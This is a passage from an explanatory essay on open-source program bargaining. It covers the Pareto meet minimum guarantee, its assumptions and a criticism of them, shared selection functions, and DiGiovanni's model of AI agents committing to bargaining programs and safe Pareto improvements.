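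The theorem guarantees each side at least its lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. These lowest payoffs together are called the Pareto meet minimum (PMM). In the bargaining game, the PMM is (2, 2), the payoffs from R.

The proof works by showing that each author can safely add certain outcomes to their program's set. In the bargaining game with lotteries, the argument runs as follows when the programs would otherwise end at O:

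1. X's author adds every outcome between R and P. All of these give Y exactly 2 and give X at least 2.
2. If Y's program accepts none of them, the result is still O, and X has lost nothing.
3. If Y's program accepts some of them, the result is one of these outcomes, and X gets at least 2 instead of 0.
4. By the same reasoning, Y's author can add every outcome between R and Q.
5. If both authors do this, both sets contain R, and each side gets at least 2.

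X's program should add these outcomes only when it would otherwise do badly. Suppose it would have agreed with some partner on a lottery that gives P nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, with expected payoffs of (2.7, 1.8). If it always included R in its set, the selection function might pick R instead, and X's expected payoff would drop to 2. Each program therefore has to examine the other's set before fixing its own.

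X's author also has a reason not to add outcomes that give Y more than 2. If X's program also accepted Q, Y's author could write Y's program to accept only Q. The fallback offers in candidate lists had the same weakness.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone knows all the payoffs.
- The authors choose their programs independently, and each program can read the other's code and recognise the renegotiation procedure in it.
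- The players can use lotteries or something similar, so that the outcomes each author needs to add exist.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current selection never makes the new selection worse for anyone.
- An author who expects to do equally well with a smaller or a larger set chooses the larger one.
- Each author is certain that the other program will not respond to the added outcomes by accepting less.

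The guarantee also covers cases where the players mispredict each other, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume only that each player chooses the best program given their own beliefs. In one of their examples, two assistants have to schedule a meeting, and each side prefers a different slot. Each side thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that never yields, so both submit programs that never yield, and the meeting does not take place. In earlier work on talk before a game, Matthew Rabin had shown that players are guaranteed their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not in general if they may be mistaken about them.

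Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the last assumption in the list is questionable. Suppose Y's program would have accepted the lottery (2.7, 1.8). If Y's author knows that X's program adds R whenever the programs would otherwise fail to agree, Y's program can refuse the lottery and accept R instead. Y then gets 2 instead of 1.8, while X drops from 2.7 to 2. One of the researchers behind the theorem accepted the criticism and sketched a repair, but was not very confident that it would work. In the repair, a program adds the outcomes only if its partner does not exploit the addition in this way.

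If the theorem can be repaired, the value of its guarantee will still vary from game to game.

| Game | Floor for each side | Each side's payoff if bargaining fails |
|---|---|---|
| The bargaining game | 2 | 0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing a dollar | 0 | 0 |
| Dividing a territory worth 100, with war as the alternative | 0 | −50 on average |

When two people divide a dollar, giving all of it to either person is efficient. Each side's lowest efficient payoff is therefore 0, which is also what it gets if they fail to agree, so the guarantee is worthless. The floor is also 0 in the territory example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, but there the guarantee rules out a war in which each side would lose 50.

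Repeated renegotiation does not guarantee any minimum gain over the PMM. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the programs may end up only slightly above it even if they improve on the previous result in every round. In the bargaining game, each author might believe that the other program will concede almost everything in the last round if their own makes only tiny concessions until then. Both programs would then make tiny concessions and finish just above (2, 2).

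### Who chooses among several optima

The renegotiation procedure needs another convention, a shared selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the programs' authors have no reason to fight over which one to use. Suppose the selection function picks P whenever both P and Q are in the overlap. If Y's author dislikes this, they can leave P out of their program's set. More generally, the programs' authors can get any result under any selection function by choosing sets that overlap only at that result. They still have to use the same function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to agreeing on a programming language.

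This argument assumes that authors adjust their programs' sets to the selection function. The generous authors in LaVictoire's setting do not, because they base their sets on what they sincerely think is fair. The shared order therefore decides whether they get P or Q. When authors adjust their sets, they conflict over the choice of sets instead of the selection function, and the theorem would limit what each side can lose in that choice.

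Garrabrant's procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* also takes the overlap of what the players accept and picks arbitrarily if the overlap contains several optima. This cannot cause a mismatch, because one procedure chooses for all the players. Two programs that each chose arbitrarily could pick different optima.

Some ideas of fairness leave only one optimum. In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each object only to the other getting more. They must then cooperate with equal probability, and the best such outcome is full cooperation. In the bargaining game, the same idea of fairness would leave R as the optimum, or an average of 2.5 each if the players had a shared coin.

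One commenter suggested applying the procedure again to the remaining optima until the players no longer cared which one it picked. The reply was that the procedure depends on each player being able to rule out outcomes through its own actions, and a player may not be able to do this once only the optima remain. In the bargaining game, for example, Y can prevent P by refusing to output it, but this leads to O unless X also changes its output.

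### Programs fixed before the bargaining starts

The PMM theorem assumes that authors commit to complete programs at the same time. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops this assumption, along with the assumptions that agents maximise expected utility and can verify each other's source code. It still assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information.

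The model has two phases, divided by the moment when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. Before that moment, each agent can commit to all or part of its program, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways, such as thinking longer. Afterward, the programs report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They either reach an agreement or lock in demands that cannot both be met, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource.

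An author chooses a candidate list in the first phase. If X's list is (P) and Y's is (Q), the negotiation has failed before either program looks for a proof.

DiGiovanni describes a proof-based program that demands the whole resource if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept this. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Against its own copy, the program finds no such proof if its proof system is sound, because neither copy would ever accept getting nothing. Both copies can then accept half. The program fights an opponent that insists on 70%. The proof search lets it take advantage of a weak opponent, but the program's author set the limit of one half.

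Waiting to see the other side's program can help an author avoid a mismatch, but it also invites the other side to demand more, as the copying programs did when they met a stubborn order. DiGiovanni describes an agent that deliberately stops itself from receiving information for this reason. Suppose X's author is still working on a sophisticated program and worries that Y's author will meanwhile commit to accepting only Q. That commitment is meant to make X give way, but it can't if X's author hasn't seen it. However, Y's author may reason the same way, and then both sides would commit without knowing what the other had done.

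DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The earlier game of choosing lists without R has several equilibria, but the programs' authors can count on reaching one only if they can predict each other's lists. An author who waits to learn the other's list may lose the chance to influence the result.

An author can still commit to part of a program early. DiGiovanni gives the example of software that keeps an AI system's initial demands separate from a renegotiation procedure wrapped around them. X's and Y's authors could each commit to replacing O with R before deciding whether to insist on P or Q.

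Safe Pareto improvements suit this purpose because they can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. But the agents, or the people overseeing them, might first lock in commitments that rule out such improvements. If Y's author commits to a program that always outputs Q and has no renegotiation step, X's offer to replace O with R has no effect, and both sides get nothing.
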